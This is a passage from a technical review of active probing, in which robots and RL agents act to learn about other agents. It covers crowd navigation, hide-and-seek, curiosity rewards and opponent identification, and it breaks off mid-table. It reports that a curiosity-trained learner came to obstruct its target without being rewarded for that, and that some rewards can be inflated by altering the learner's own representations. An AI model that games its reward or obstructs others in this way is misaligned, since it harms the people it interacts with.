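Planning a probe for even one driver takes considerable computation, because the robot must work out the person's best response to every plan it considers. In *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering*, Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025) put the 2016 method's computation time at about 0.3 seconds per planning step for one person. They wanted a robot that could move through a crowd and estimate everyone's personality from how they walked. They described personality with three numbers from the psychologist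 Hans Eysenck's model: psychoticism, extraversion and neuroticism.

A neural network trained on data from a crowd simulator predicts how a person with a given personality would move among others. The network replaces a separate optimisation for each person, so the robot can plan for 30 people in 0.46 seconds. At each step, the robot samples many paths, predicts how the crowd would respond to each, and calculates how its belief about each person would change. It chooses the path with the best combination of progress, collision avoidance and total information gain across everyone within range. Using this total steers the robot towards people it knows little about, because another encounter with a familiar person would hardly change its belief.

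Ji and colleagues compared this robot with one that had the same goals but no reward for information. On average, probing lowered the error in the personality estimates by 29.2% and the entropy of the beliefs by 79.9%. These are averages over ten settings, with five crowd sizes in each of two spaces, a ring-shaped corridor and an open room. Their results for each setting give the following reductions:

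| People in the crowd | Error, ring | Error, room | Entropy, ring | Entropy, room |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 52% | 52% | 99% | 90% |
| 5 | 23% | 23% | 99.9% | 83% |
| 10 | 31% | 34% | 98% | 77% |
| 30 | 29% | 30% | 86% | 73% |
| 100 | 13% | 6% | 51% | 42% |

Probing helps less in dense crowds, mainly because the passive robot improves. With one person in the ring, the passive robot observed 82 close encounters, while the probing robot observed 2,029. With 100 people, the passive robot observed about 103,000, slightly more than the probing robot, and its error fell from 3.46 to 2.13. People in a crowded corridor constantly react to each other, so a robot that only watches sees much of the variety it would otherwise have to create. When Ji and colleagues tripled the ring's size, with 30 people in it, the passive robot did worse again, while the probing robot still converged.

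Entropy fell much more than error. With five people in the ring, the probing robot was almost certain of its estimates, but they were only 23% more accurate than the passive robot's. This may be partly because Ji and colleagues added random noise to the simulated people's movements, which the robot's predictions did not include. A reward for information gain encourages the robot to become certain, but its certainty reflects accuracy only to the extent that its model of people is right. The 29.2% figure is therefore the better measure of what the robot learned.

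### From simulated crowds to people

Ji and colleagues then asked 20 adults to steer a figure through a simulated crowd that included the probing robot. The robot's estimates had a correlation of 0.47 with the participants' answers to a personality questionnaire. The robot correctly classified 14 of the 20 people as active or shy, while always guessing the more common class would have been right for 11. The reported p-value for the correlation, below 0.001, seems to come from counting each person's three trait scores as separate observations, since 20 independent pairs would give about 0.02. The study had no passive robot for comparison, so it does not show how much probing helped.

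Another study with the same 20 people did make that comparison. They watched videos of either the probing or the passive robot moving through a simulated crowd, and judged whether two highlighted members of the crowd were aggressive or shy. They were right 81.5% of the time when the robot probed and 63.9% when it did not. In crowds of five, accuracy was 78.8% with the probing robot and 40.9% with the passive one. In crowds of 30, viewers of the passive robot reached 83.3%, and the two conditions did not differ significantly. Because people made these judgements, the difference cannot have come from the robot's method of inference. The probing robot made the crowd's behaviour more revealing to the viewers.

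Ji and colleagues hope to use such a robot to help diagnose autism. They had 7 autistic and 8 neurotypical participants play a version of the game. The robot's estimates for the autistic participants were more extreme and became certain sooner, which the researchers attribute to restricted and repetitive behaviour.

This evidence is very preliminary. The autistic participants' intelligence scores, where available, ranged from 60 to 90, and all but one of the neurotypical participants scored between 105 and 130. The exception scored 85 and produced estimates as extreme as those of the autistic group. The groups also differed in sex ratio and practice time. Ji and colleagues again did not include a passive robot, so nobody knows whether probing made the groups easier to tell apart.

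### More contact, less information

A robot that provokes more reactions does not necessarily learn more. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that plays hide-and-seek against a hider that follows one of several possible routes. When the hider sees the robot, it makes the same evasive move whatever its route. A robot that simply chases the hider keeps triggering this move and learns little about the route. Ghose and colleagues' robot instead drives the hider towards a place where the possible routes diverge, then moves out of the hider's view and watches which way the hider goes.

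In a demonstration with real robots, this seeker caught the hider in 27 time steps on average. A seeker that explored at random took 39 steps longer, and one that chased the hider took 24 longer. None of the driving studies came this close to a comparison with random probing, and the result suggests that planning helped beyond the effect of contact alone. But one of the researchers steered the hider along the prescribed routes, so the demonstration does not show how the method would work against people who choose their own.

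In a simulated kitchen, Ghose and colleagues also tested an information-gain planner adapted from Sadigh and colleagues. A robot and a simulated person took turns preparing one of 30 meals, and only the person knew which. The meals took 18.7 steps on average. The information-gain planner added 7.0 steps, compared with 11.0 for a planner that inferred the goal without seeking information and 0.7 for Ghose and colleagues' own method.

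In a trial with a physical robot, the information-gain planner fetched an onion when the person was making a smoothie. Fetching an ingredient that few recipes use can quickly narrow down what the person is making, but the ingredient is useless if the guess is wrong. The proposed method prefers steps that many recipes share, such as fetching water, and leaves the person to make the choice that reveals the recipe. A robot can thus probe during a shared task by helping in ways that suit many possible goals. Ghose and colleagues add that passive observation is enough where people often reach such revealing choices without help.

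### When the model of the person is wrong

Each of these robots interprets reactions through a model of how people behave. Sadigh and colleagues' car considers only two models, an attentive driver and a distracted one. Suppose an attentive driver reaches the intersection, sees the car inching forward, and keeps going because they expect it to stop. Neither model describes this driver well, but the distracted one predicts the action better, so the car's belief shifts towards "distracted", and more probing of the same kind would strengthen the mistake.

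Ji and colleagues tested the effect of this kind of error. They controlled the simulated crowd with the original crowd simulator, while the robot kept predicting with its neural network, which only approximates that simulator. The robot could still tell aggressive, normal and shy people apart, but it overestimated how aggressive the normal ones were. A robot that only has to rank people could tolerate this error, but it might be a problem for one that has to decide how closely it can safely pass someone.

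The same model also affects safety. With real drivers, Sadigh and colleagues' probing car behaved more cautiously once it had evidence that the driver was distracted. It moved back into its own lane, braked less sharply, or backed away from the intersection. But the car avoids collisions by predicting what the driver will do, and it weighs a possible collision against other terms in its reward. A driver who reacts more slowly than either candidate model predicts could still hit it. In *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh (2017) warns that robots can endanger people by relying on inaccurate models learned from data.

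Sunberg and colleagues use a stricter safeguard. Before their planner chooses an action, they remove every option that would leave the car unable to stop if the vehicle ahead braked as hard as physically possible. This check does not depend on whether the driver ahead is attentive. A probing car could apply the same kind of limit before searching for informative actions, but this would rule out some of the most revealing ones.

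### Comfort and consent

People may dislike being probed even when the probe is safe. Sadigh and colleagues note that people may not always react well, but they did not ask their drivers how they felt about being tested. A probe may also make a driver more aggressive, which would violate the assumption that φ stays fixed.

Ji and colleagues made the robot somewhat less likely to interact, then asked 20 adult players whether any of the other figures had behaved unacceptably. 80% said none had. In the study with autistic participants, they also reduced the robot's tendency to probe a player as their encounters added up, and let it recover slowly once the robot had moved away. They saw no outbursts or signs of impatience among the autistic participants. All of this took place on a computer screen, where a robot that comes too close can at worst annoy the player.

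The adults had signed consent forms, but the researchers did not tell them that one of the figures might be a robot. Knowing this could have changed how they moved. A robot in a public place would estimate the personalities of people who had not consented at all. Ji and colleagues suggest that it could keep only the proportion of each personality type in the crowd. It would still have to classify each person first.

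## A learner trained by curiosity to provoke new behaviour

The robots in the driving and crowd studies started with a model of how people behave and probed to fill in a missing detail, such as whether a driver was attentive. The grid-world learner built by Shu and colleagues, which opened a new gap in a wall, has no such model. It has no list of candidate policies and assumes nothing about the target's rewards. It learns to imitate the target from scratch and also learns which of its own actions will make the target do something new. Shu and colleagues compared it with a random prober and a passive observer on the same four tasks.

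### How the learner works

A neural network called the behaviour tracker compresses the target's trajectory so far (its past states and actions) into a vector, m. An imitator predicts the target's next action from the current state and m. The current state alone may not be enough for this prediction, because a target standing in a corridor could be on its way to fetch something or on its way back.

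The tracker and the imitator train together on the target's observed actions. They minimise the imitation loss, which is the average of

−log π̂(a_t | s_t, m_t),

where s_t is the state at step t, a_t the action the target took, m_t the summary of its earlier behaviour and π̂ the imitator's prediction. If the imitator gave the target's actual move a probability of 0.9, the loss for that step is about 0.11. If it gave the move only 0.1, the loss is 2.3.

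A separate probing policy chooses the learner's own actions. Its reward is the squared change in m,

r_t = ‖m_{t+1} − m_t‖²,

which adds up the squared changes in all of the vector's entries. If m has two entries and moves from (0.2, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.2), the reward is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. The learner receives no reward for completing a task of its own. It also needs no set of possible targets, unlike the learner in *Agent Probing Interaction Policies* (2019), which probes to identify the other agent's type.

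Shu and colleagues train the probing policy with an actor-critic method. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation, and the actor chooses the actions. When an action leads to more reward than the critic estimated, the actor becomes more likely to choose it again. This helps with probing because the learner may have to make several unrewarded moves before the target reacts, and the critic's estimates allow those moves to be reinforced for the reward that comes later.

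Training alternates between two updates. In one, the tracker and the imitator learn from the behaviour the learner has just provoked. In the other, the probing policy learns from the changes in m, while the tracker stays frozen. If the tracker weren't frozen, training could increase the reward by altering the tracker instead of finding better probes. For example, if the tracker multiplied every entry of m by 10, the reward would rise a hundredfold even if the target behaved exactly as before.

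*RIDE* (Raileanu and Rocktäschel, 2020) uses a similar reward for a single agent exploring a maze. The agent's reward is the distance between its learned representations of consecutive states. *RIDE* takes the same precaution of never updating the representations with the reward signal, because the agent could otherwise increase its reward by moving its representations further apart.

Freezing the tracker fixes the scale of m only temporarily. If the tracker doubles m and the imitator halves the weights it applies to m, the imitation loss stays the same but the probing reward quadruples. The reward can therefore rise or fall between updates for reasons unrelated to the target, and the critic has to keep adjusting.

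### Four tasks and one training setting

In the four tasks, the target has to get past a wall, find its way through a maze, complete a construction or sort objects. Each learner trained in a single setting of the task. Shu and colleagues then tested the learned models in randomly generated settings to see whether they could do what the target would have done.

They compared five methods. One was the learner described above, and two others trained a probing policy with different curiosity rewards. The last two were a random prober and a passive learner. The success rates of learned probing, random probing and passive learning were:

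| Task | Learned probing | Random probing | Passive observation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Passing a wall | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Maze | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Construction | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Sorting | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0 |

Learned probing had the highest success rate in every task, but its advantage over random probing varied. In sorting, random probing produced 0.80 of the 0.82 gain, so learning to probe added almost nothing. Random probing produced about a third of the gain in construction, 0.02 of the 0.60 gain in the wall task, and none of the gain in the maze.

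Averaged over the four tasks, the success rates are 0.58 for learned probing, 0.29 for random probing and 0.06 for passive observation. The random prober's average comes mostly from sorting, so it overstates how well random probing does on the other tasks. Without sorting, the averages are 0.50, 0.12 and 0.08.

The difference probably depends on how many steps a useful probe takes. If almost any disturbance makes the target change its plan, a random prober will soon see a wide range of behaviour. If the learner has to reach a particular place and then change something there, random actions will rarely do it. For example, if a probe takes six particular moves in a row and there are five moves to choose from each time, a random prober will complete it on average once in 15,625 attempts.

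Success rates can also exaggerate differences between models. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and any mistake causes failure. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.90 succeeds 12% of the time, while one that gets each step right with probability 0.95 succeeds 36% of the time. The passive model may therefore have learned something about the target and predicted many moves correctly, even though its success rate in the maze was zero.

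Shu and colleagues give no error bars. If each success rate came from 100 independent tests, the difference of 0.02 in sorting would have a standard error of about 0.06, so it could easily be chance. The differences between learned and random probing in the other tasks would be too large to attribute to chance. But this calculation covers only the choice of test settings. Reinforcement learning results can also vary quite a lot with the random seed used in training, and the table doesn't report that variation. There seems to be no published replication on the same tasks.

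### Other ways to reward curiosity

The models learned with the squared change in m also did better in new settings than those learned with the two other curiosity rewards. Curiosity rewards usually measure either novelty or surprise. A count-based reward is larger for situations the learner has seldom visited, and a prediction-error reward is larger when the learner fails to predict what happens next. Neither has to involve the target. For example, a learner could earn a count-based reward by exploring empty parts of a grid while the target carried on as before.

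Surprise can also come from noise. Raileanu and Rocktäschel tested agents in a maze containing a ball that changed to a random colour whenever the agent took a certain action. An agent rewarded for prediction error was drawn to the ball because it could never predict the next colour, and it performed worse in the maze.

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, show that better training would not remove this problem. In their example, a machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, or turn on a display that produces random digits and colours by a known rule. They prove that, with a long enough horizon, every optimal policy skips the inspection under either a count-based reward or a reward for surprising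 observations, because the display keeps producing varied output even though the agent has nothing left to learn about it.

The later experiment most similar to that of Shu and colleagues compares several of these rewards. Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, placed a simulated infant in a room with two balls and a scripted caregiver. The caregiver only watches until the infant points at something and holds the pose for five time steps. Pointing at the caregiver starts a game of hide and seek. Pointing at one ball makes the caregiver roll it to the infant, and pointing at the other makes the caregiver throw it around the room.

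The infant received no reward for pointing or playing. Doyle and colleagues trained it with five curiosity rewards, using three random seeds for each, and compared the results with random actions. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the infant set off each game:

| Infant's reward | Hide and seek | Rolling | Throwing | Any game |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (random actions) | 30 | 9 | 0 | 39 |
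| Prediction error | 7 | 64 | 2 | 73 |
| Disagreement among ten models | 38 | 35 | 14 | 87 |
| Novelty | 15 | 53 | 23 | 91 |
| Learning progress, recent model | 23 | 14 | 4 | 42 |
| Learning progress, averaged model | 7 | 3 | 4 | 14 |

The learning-progress rewards measure how much the infant's predictions have improved, compared either with its model from some steps earlier or with a running average of its past models. With the running average, the infant set off fewer games than when it acted at random, so a curiosity reward does not guarantee more interaction.

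The prediction-error reward led to plenty of interaction but little variety. The infant mostly got the caregiver to roll the ball, then knocked it back and forth between its own arms. Its predictions of the ball's movement stayed poor, so it kept earning reward. Infants trained with the novelty and disagreement rewards had the most varied experience, and their models predicted other infants' experiences significantly better than the random infant's model did.

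However, the infant rewarded for progress over a recent model set off games in only 42% of episodes, about as often as the random infant, and its model also predicted well. Provoking more behaviour is therefore not always necessary for a good model and doesn't always make the model much better.

In a second experiment, Doyle and colleagues varied the share of episodes in which the caregiver responded, from 1% to 99%. Infants with responsive caregivers became much better at predicting balls and caregivers in lively scenes, and only slightly worse in quiet ones. This suggests that a learner can provoke behaviour without losing much accuracy in ordinary situations. However, the infants' models predict the whole scene, including the infant's own body, so the results do not measure how well the infant learned the caregiver's policy. Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020) had earlier studied a curious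 agent that learned about others by choosing where to look, without intervening.

### Why a change in behaviour may reveal little

The squared change in m avoids some of these problems because m summarises only the target's behaviour. The learner gets no reward for visiting an empty corner of the grid unless going there affects the target. But the reward measures how much the target's behaviour changes rather than how much the learner can infer from the change about the target's policy, which is what it needs to know.

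Take again the two equally likely candidates, A and B, and the probe after which A goes left with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.2. Suppose that either would otherwise keep going straight, and that blocking a corridor makes both of them turn back. If any turn moves m by a distance of 1 and going straight leaves m where it is, the probing rewards compare as follows:

| Probe | Expected squared change in m | Information gain |
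|---|---:|---:|
| Block the corridor | 1.00 | 0 bits |
| Use the other probe | 0.55 | 0.40 bits |

A learner that maximises the change in m blocks the corridor, even though it could have predicted the result. It also gets no reward when the target ignores the other probe, although the target's ignoring it raises the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.89. Similarly, a driver who doesn't react to a nudge may reveal more than one who brakes.

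What m contains depends on the data. If the data cover many different targets, the tracker can lower the imitation loss by recording in m which kind of target it is observing. If all the data come from a single target with a fixed policy, recording this wouldn't lower the loss, so m will mostly describe what the target is doing at the moment. A large change in m then means that the target has switched from one activity to another. Such switches may well expose the imitator to new states, which is how rewarding them could help, but the reward doesn't measure whether those states are new.

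The learner could also collect the reward repeatedly. If it keeps opening and closing a gate, and the target changes course each time, m may jump back and forth between the same two points. If the points are 1 apart, 50 jumps earn a total reward of 50, even if the imitator could predict all but the first few. Raileanu and Rocktäschel faced the same problem and divided their reward by the square root of the number of visits to the new state in the current episode, so the fourth visit to a state earns half as much as the first. *An Evaluation Study of Intrinsic Motivation Techniques applied to Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that this scaling generally improves results, especially in hard-to-explore environments.

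A squared change is a much safer reward when the thing that changes is a true belief. Before an observation, the average of the beliefs that could follow it equals the current belief, since a learner that expected to become more confident in A should already be more confident in A. As a result, the expected squared changes over a whole interaction add up to

E‖b_T‖² − ‖b_0‖²,

where b_0 is the first belief and b_T the last. With two equally likely candidates, the total can never exceed 0.5, however long the learner goes on. Viteri and colleagues prove that if the list of possible worlds is finite and each has a positive probability, this reward always gives a higher total to a policy that is strictly more informative, provided that it is undiscounted and the interaction may continue indefinitely. They prove the same for information gain. The vector m isn't a belief, so neither the limit nor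 the theorem applies to it.

Even when a learner's beliefs are true, its choices can depend on how the reward measures changes in them. Viteri and colleagues consider a choice between learning four independent coin flips at once and learning only three of them, one by one. The squared reward is higher for learning all four (0.94 against 0.44). A reward for the absolute change in each probability is higher for learning three (3 against 1.875), because it counts each small update in full. The Jensen-Shannon reward that Wang and colleagues gave their car has the same defect. Without discounting, it is 0.93 for three flips and 0.83 for all four.

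Squaring has the opposite effect on movement along a straight line in m. A single jump of length 2 brings a reward of 4, while two steps of length 1 bring only 2 in total. The reward therefore favours provoking a sudden change in the target over leading it gradually to the same behaviour.

The learner can also receive reward it did nothing to cause when the target behaves randomly. If the target chooses between two routes by a coin toss, m will change whenever the choice affects what the target does next. Raileanu and Rocktäschel's representation is less affected by noise because they train it to predict which action the agent took, which does little to make it record anything the agent cannot influence. The tracker has to record whatever helps to predict the target, whether or not the learner influenced it.

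A reward that does not depend on the learner's ignorance can stay high throughout training. Novelty and prediction error shrink as training goes on, and Raileanu and Rocktäschel found that agents relying on them could get trapped in one part of a maze. Their own reward stayed well above the others after 100 million frames. A prober with such a persistent reward, however, will keep disturbing the target after it has learned what it can. *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) instead rewards the learner for information gain and lowers the weight on that reward from match to match.

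### From probing to obstruction

As training went on, Shu and colleagues' learner gradually began obstructing the target, although nobody had rewarded it for making the target fail. Obstruction reliably changes what another agent does, and if the target finds a new route, the learner can block it again. Opening a gap may change the target's behaviour just as much, but only until the target has gone through.

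A related tendency appears in Raileanu and Rocktäschel's mazes, where no other agent is present. Their agent, which is rewarded for its impact, received on average about seven times as much reward for opening a door as for turning left or right, while novelty and prediction-error rewards were nearly the same for both. Such an agent concentrates on whatever it can alter. The researchers suggest that future methods distinguish desirable from undesirable impact, so that an agent can explore safely.

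A simple remedy would be to penalize the learner for delaying the target. Suppose blocking a corridor and opening a gap each bring a probing reward of 1, and the block delays the target by 8 steps. A penalty of 0.1 per step reduces the reward for blocking to 0.2 and leaves the reward for opening the gap at 1. Applying the penalty requires some knowledge of what the target is trying to do, which the learner may not have at the start. Ghose and colleagues' kitchen robot, which probed by doing chores that suited many recipes, could avoid obstruction because it already knew the possible goals.

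A learner that keeps blocking the target will also collect data with many detours and perhaps few undisturbed runs. This may have helped in Shu and colleagues' tests, because a randomly generated wall poses much the same problem for the target as a learner standing in its way. It might help less if the model is meant to predict the target's undisturbed behaviour.

Shu and colleagues also gave the learned models to agents that had to collaborate or compete with the target, and the models improved performance in both cases. The test is relevant because a partner or rival changes the target's situation by acting, so it must predict behaviour that the target would not show alone. Knowledge gained by obstructing the target is likely to be more useful to a rival, who wants to know how the target copes when blocked. The targets in all these experiments followed scripts, and Shu and colleagues assumed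 that the targets behaved truthfully. A person who noticed the obstruction might have stopped cooperating or misled the learner.

### The missing comparison with varied passive data

The passive learner in this comparison watched the target in only one fixed setting, then had to reproduce the target's behaviour in settings that differed at random. More hours of watching would hardly have helped, because the setting never changed. The results show that probing can make up for this lack of variety, but not that it is better than watching the target in many settings.

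Passive learning has worked with richer data. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network called ToMnet to predict what new agents would do from their past behaviour. The agents moved through 11-by-11 grids with randomly placed walls and objects. In one experiment, ToMnet was given a new agent's path through a single grid, then predicted the agent's next move and which object it would choose in another grid. Its predictions broadly matched what the agents did.

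ToMnet also separated agents by a difference that Rabinowitz and colleagues had not known about. It sorted their memoryless agents into those that explored by following the wall on their right and those that followed the wall on their left. ToMnet never interacted with any of the agents. It had learned from 120 of them in varied grids and could recognise the pattern in others. These results can't be compared with the 0.71 or the 0.36, which are success rates on Shu and colleagues' tasks, but they make it unlikely that passivity alone explains the zeros in the table.

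The random prober's results don't show how a passive learner would do in varied environments either. In sorting, its random actions may have had much the same effect as shuffling the objects between episodes, and if so, a passive learner with shuffled objects might also have come close to 0.80. In the maze, a random prober could interact with the target for a long time without producing anything like a new maze, so its success rate of zero is weak evidence of how a passive learner would do after watching the target in 50 different mazes.

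Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran the three-way comparison that is missing here, though for a learner that infers the target's rewards. The learner observes the target in one fixed environment, in several chosen at random, or in several that the learner chooses. In the third case, it decides where the next demonstration takes place but does not act alongside the target.

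The learner considers several reward functions that could explain the demonstrations so far. For each available environment, it finds the policy that would lose the least reward on average, compared with what it could achieve if it knew which function was correct. It then picks the environment where this smallest average loss is largest. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely. If both lead to the same best path through a maze, the loss is zero, and the learner has no reason to choose that maze. If one function makes the left exit worth 10 and the other makes the right exit worth 10, any choice of exit loses 5 on average, so the learner asks to see the target there. Unlike the squared change in m, this criterion ignores differences in behaviour that don't affect what the learner should do.

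Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the inferred rewards in environments where nobody had demonstrated the task. They trained a new policy on each inferred reward function and scored it on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the expert's performance. Every learner had seen 50 demonstrations. The last three tasks involve simulated bodies with altered gravity or proportions:

| Task | One fixed environment | Random environments | Chosen environments |
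|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Continuous maze | 52 ± 7 | 53 ± 12 | 71 ± 2 |
| Hopper | 34 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 52 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 16 ± 7 | 40 ± 11 | 35 ± 13 |
| Swimmer | 44 ± 8 | 53 ± 5 | 69 ± 12 |

The ranges are standard errors. On average, varying the environments at random raised the score from about 37 to 51, and choosing them raised it further to 57, so roughly two thirds of the improvement came from variety alone, as in Amin and Singh's mazes. Choosing the environments helped a lot in the continuous maze and perhaps in Swimmer, but not in Hopper or HalfCheetah, where the small differences in favour of random environments are within the noise.

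In a smaller maze with three goals, the learner that designed its own mazes located all three after three rounds, while learners with a fixed maze or random mazes did not. Some random mazes were unsolvable, so the demonstrations in them gave no information. *CRED* (2026) describes a method for learning people's preferences that also searches for informative environments. In all but one comparison, the method did better than versions that sampled environments at random.

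It is less clear whether variety would have helped Shu and colleagues' passive learner, because that learner imitates actions and does not infer rewards. Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested an imitation method that learns from several randomly selected environments. It scored 53 in Hopper, about the same as the reward learners, but −52 in the continuous maze, far worse than acting at random. They suggest that their environments may have differed too much for this method. Plain cloning from a single environment scored 22 in the maze and −6 in Hopper. In Swimmer it scored 130, well above the expert and every other learner, because the copied movements kept working when the body and gravity changed.

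## Learning to identify which of many possible agents one is facing

Shu and colleagues' learner had to study its target from scratch. A learner that expects to meet many targets can instead practise against a population of them before facing one it does not know. Similarly, an experienced poker player may need only a few hands to recognise which familiar type of player a stranger is. During practice, the designer knows which target is playing and can use this knowledge to train the learner, but afterwards the learner can rely only on the target's behaviour.

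During practice, the designer can reward the learner for identifying the target, for its score in the game, or for a mixture of the two.

### Rewarding identification

One early method of this kind probed physical surroundings instead of agents. Zhou, Pinto and Gupta (2019), in *Environment Probing Interaction Policies*, trained simulated robots whose physical conditions changed from one episode to the next. In the Hopper task, a one-legged robot had to hop forward quickly with varying body masses, joint damping and ground friction. In the Striker task, a robot arm had to hit an object of varying mass and damping so that the object stopped at a goal.

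The robot begins with ten probing steps. A neural network compresses the record of these steps into a short vector, and a separate task policy receives the vector as an extra input. To train the probing policy, Zhou and colleagues compared two models that predict what will happen next during the task. One uses only the current state and action, while the other also uses the vector. The reward is

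r = (prediction error without the vector) − (prediction error with the vector).

A probe therefore earns reward only if its result helps to predict later events. The table compares this method with several alternatives. Higher is better in Hopper, and lower is better in Striker:

| Information available to the task policy | Hopper, reward | Striker, distance from goal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Current state only | 1,025 ± 49 | 0.297 ± 0.068 |
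| Ten random steps | 1,101 ± 27 | 0.410 ± 0.047 |
| Its own last ten steps | 1,143 ± 156 | 0.259 ± 0.038 |
| Ten steps trained on task reward | 1,057 ± 310 | 0.458 ± 0.004 |
| Ten steps trained on prediction | 1,303 ± 173 | 0.162 ± 0.015 |
| The true physical parameters | 1,474 ± 205 | 0.133 ± 0.034 |

Random probing produced 76 points of the 278-point gain in Hopper and made performance worse in Striker, so planning the probes mattered. The policy that used its own last ten steps, the closest to a passive learner, achieved less than half of the gain in both tasks.

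However, the robot returned to its starting position after probing, so the probes could not disrupt the task. When Zhou and colleagues removed this reset, the Hopper score fell to 1,193 ± 304, and the Striker robot did about as well as the policy given only the current state. A learner that probes another agent usually cannot reset the interaction either.

*Agent Probing Interaction Policies*, by Ghiya, Azeez and Miller, extends this approach to other agents. A classifier reads the record of an episode and gives each type of target a probability. The probing policy's reward arrives at the last step and is

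r = log q(i | τ),

where i is the target's true type, τ is the record of the episode and q is the classifier's probability. This is Shu and colleagues' imitation loss with the sign reversed, applied to the target's type instead of its next action. With an ideal classifier, maximising this reward on average is the same as maximising information gain about the type. Unlike Shu and colleagues' reward for changes in behaviour, it gives the learner no credit for provoking a reaction that every type would have.

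Like the behaviour tracker, the classifier stays frozen while the probing policy trains. It then trains on fresh episodes from that policy.

In one experiment, the target was either a predator, which approached the learner, or a prey, which fled. The target moved on a 4-by-4 grid with obstacles and reacted only when the learner was in its line of sight. Each episode started with the learner out of view. The trained learner moved into view and watched how the target reacted, and the classifier could then recognise the target's type. When the learner moved at random, the classifier did no better than guessing. Ghiya and colleagues plot the accuracy over training but don't give a final percentage.

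The random baseline may have been unfairly weak, because the researchers seem to have passed the random episodes to a classifier trained on the probing policy's episodes. On such a small grid, a learner moving at random for 20 steps should quite often enter the target's view, so a classifier trained on random episodes might have done better than guessing.

Another experiment used nine types of target. Four followed fixed rules: move in the same direction as the learner, in the opposite direction, or a quarter-turn to one side or the other. Four more followed noisy versions of these rules, and one moved at random. The classifier easily learned to tell the four fixed rules apart, but had much more trouble once the noisy types were included. It did worse on noisy targets when given longer records. An ideal classifier could ignore the extra data, so this points to a failure in training. The task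 also required little planning, because in open space any move by the learner produces a different response under each fixed rule.

Like information gain, this reward doesn't account for the harm a probe might cause. Ghiya and colleagues' learner walked into the predator's view as readily as into the prey's. Ghiya and colleagues warn that a car trained this way might drive straight at another driver to see whether they swerve.

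### Rewarding only the score

A designer can instead reward nothing but the score and leave the learner to work out whether probing is worthwhile. This is the Bayes-adaptive formulation, which treats the learner's belief as part of the state. If s is the state of the game and b the belief, the value of the best policy satisfies

V(s, b) = max over a of E[r + γV(s′, b′)],

where a is the learner's action, r its reward, γ the discount factor, and s′ and b′ the state and belief that follow. As in other POMDPs, the equation needs no separate term for information, so a probe pays only if a better belief will lead to better choices.

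Suppose a learner faces one of two equally likely partners. A safe response earns 5 points a round with either, while a response tailored to one partner earns 8 with that partner and 0 with the other. The learner can give up 4 points to identify the partner for certain. With one round left, probing yields 8 − 4 = 4 points, less than the 5 from the safe response. With two rounds left, it yields 16 − 4 = 12, more than the 10 from playing safe. The probe provides one bit of information in both cases, but it is worth using only when two rounds remain.

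Carmel and Markovitch's lookahead applied the same principle to automata. Calculating the best policy exactly is intractable in most larger problems, so Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning*, trained a neural network to approximate it. Their method, MeLIBA, practises with targets drawn from a population and has two parts:

- An encoder turns the interaction so far into a belief about two hidden variables. One is permanent and describes the target's type. The other is temporary and describes its current condition, such as how many times in a row the learner has cooperated. A decoder uses both to predict the target's future actions, and the errors in these predictions train the encoder.
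- A policy receives the state of the game together with the means and variances that describe the belief. It therefore has information about how uncertain the belief is, and can learn when to act on its best guess and when to find out more. Only the score trains this policy.

Zintgraf and colleagues tested MeLIBA on 13 rounds of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. If both swerve, each gets 1, and if neither does, each loses 1. The three possible opponents swerve only after the learner has swerved once, twice or three times in a row, respectively. MeLIBA learned to swerve until the opponent did too, then to swerve only as often as it needed to go straight safely. Its permanent variable separated the three opponents within a round or two, and its temporary variable counted the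 learner's swerves.

The learner adapted impressively, but it had to give up almost nothing for the information. Without discounting, a player could earn 49, 33 and 25 points against the three opponents whether or not it knew the opponent's type from the start, because it has to swerve to make any of them yield, and the same swerves reveal the type. Knowing the type is still useful, since a player who followed the pattern that suits the strictest opponent against all three would average 28 points instead of 35.7.

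In the game of Chicken, a version of MeLIBA with only the permanent variable did worse because it could not represent an opponent that keeps count. RL², a recurrent network with no explicit model of the opponent, learned the best strategy as quickly as MeLIBA.

In the other game, Treasure Hunt, the learner and one of three possible partners collect coloured coins and take them to matching banks. Two of the partners each prefer one colour and the third alternates, so the learner does best by collecting whatever its partner leaves. MeLIBA scored 10.1, RL² 7.7 and a policy that couldn't adapt 1.3. Versions of MeLIBA without a temporary variable did as well as the full version. The learner could see the whole grid and every move its partner made, so it could discover the partner's preference just by watching. The results show the value of modelling the partner, but no comparison in either game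 measures what probing added.

### Bonuses that fade

A policy that trains only on its score may never discover a useful probe. The probe brings no immediate reward, and its result is useless until the learner has also learned how to respond to it. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration*, deal with this by adding a temporary reward for identification. At each step of training, their learner receives

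r = r_game + c · q(i),

where q(i) is the probability that a classifier gives to the true target. The weight c falls steadily to zero during training, so the finished policy has to justify its probes by their effect on the score. The learner could not collect the bonus after training anyway, because nobody would tell it which target it was facing.

The clearest evidence comes from a cooking game. The learner and its partner work in separate rooms and pass ingredients over a counter. Each partner prefers one of nine recipes and ignores everything that does not belong to it. A wall hides the lower half of the kitchen, and the learner can find out more about its partner by going there, though the trip earns nothing in itself. Over five episodes with each new partner, the success rates were:

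| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| Game reward, classifier and identification bonus | 0.553 ± 0.029 |
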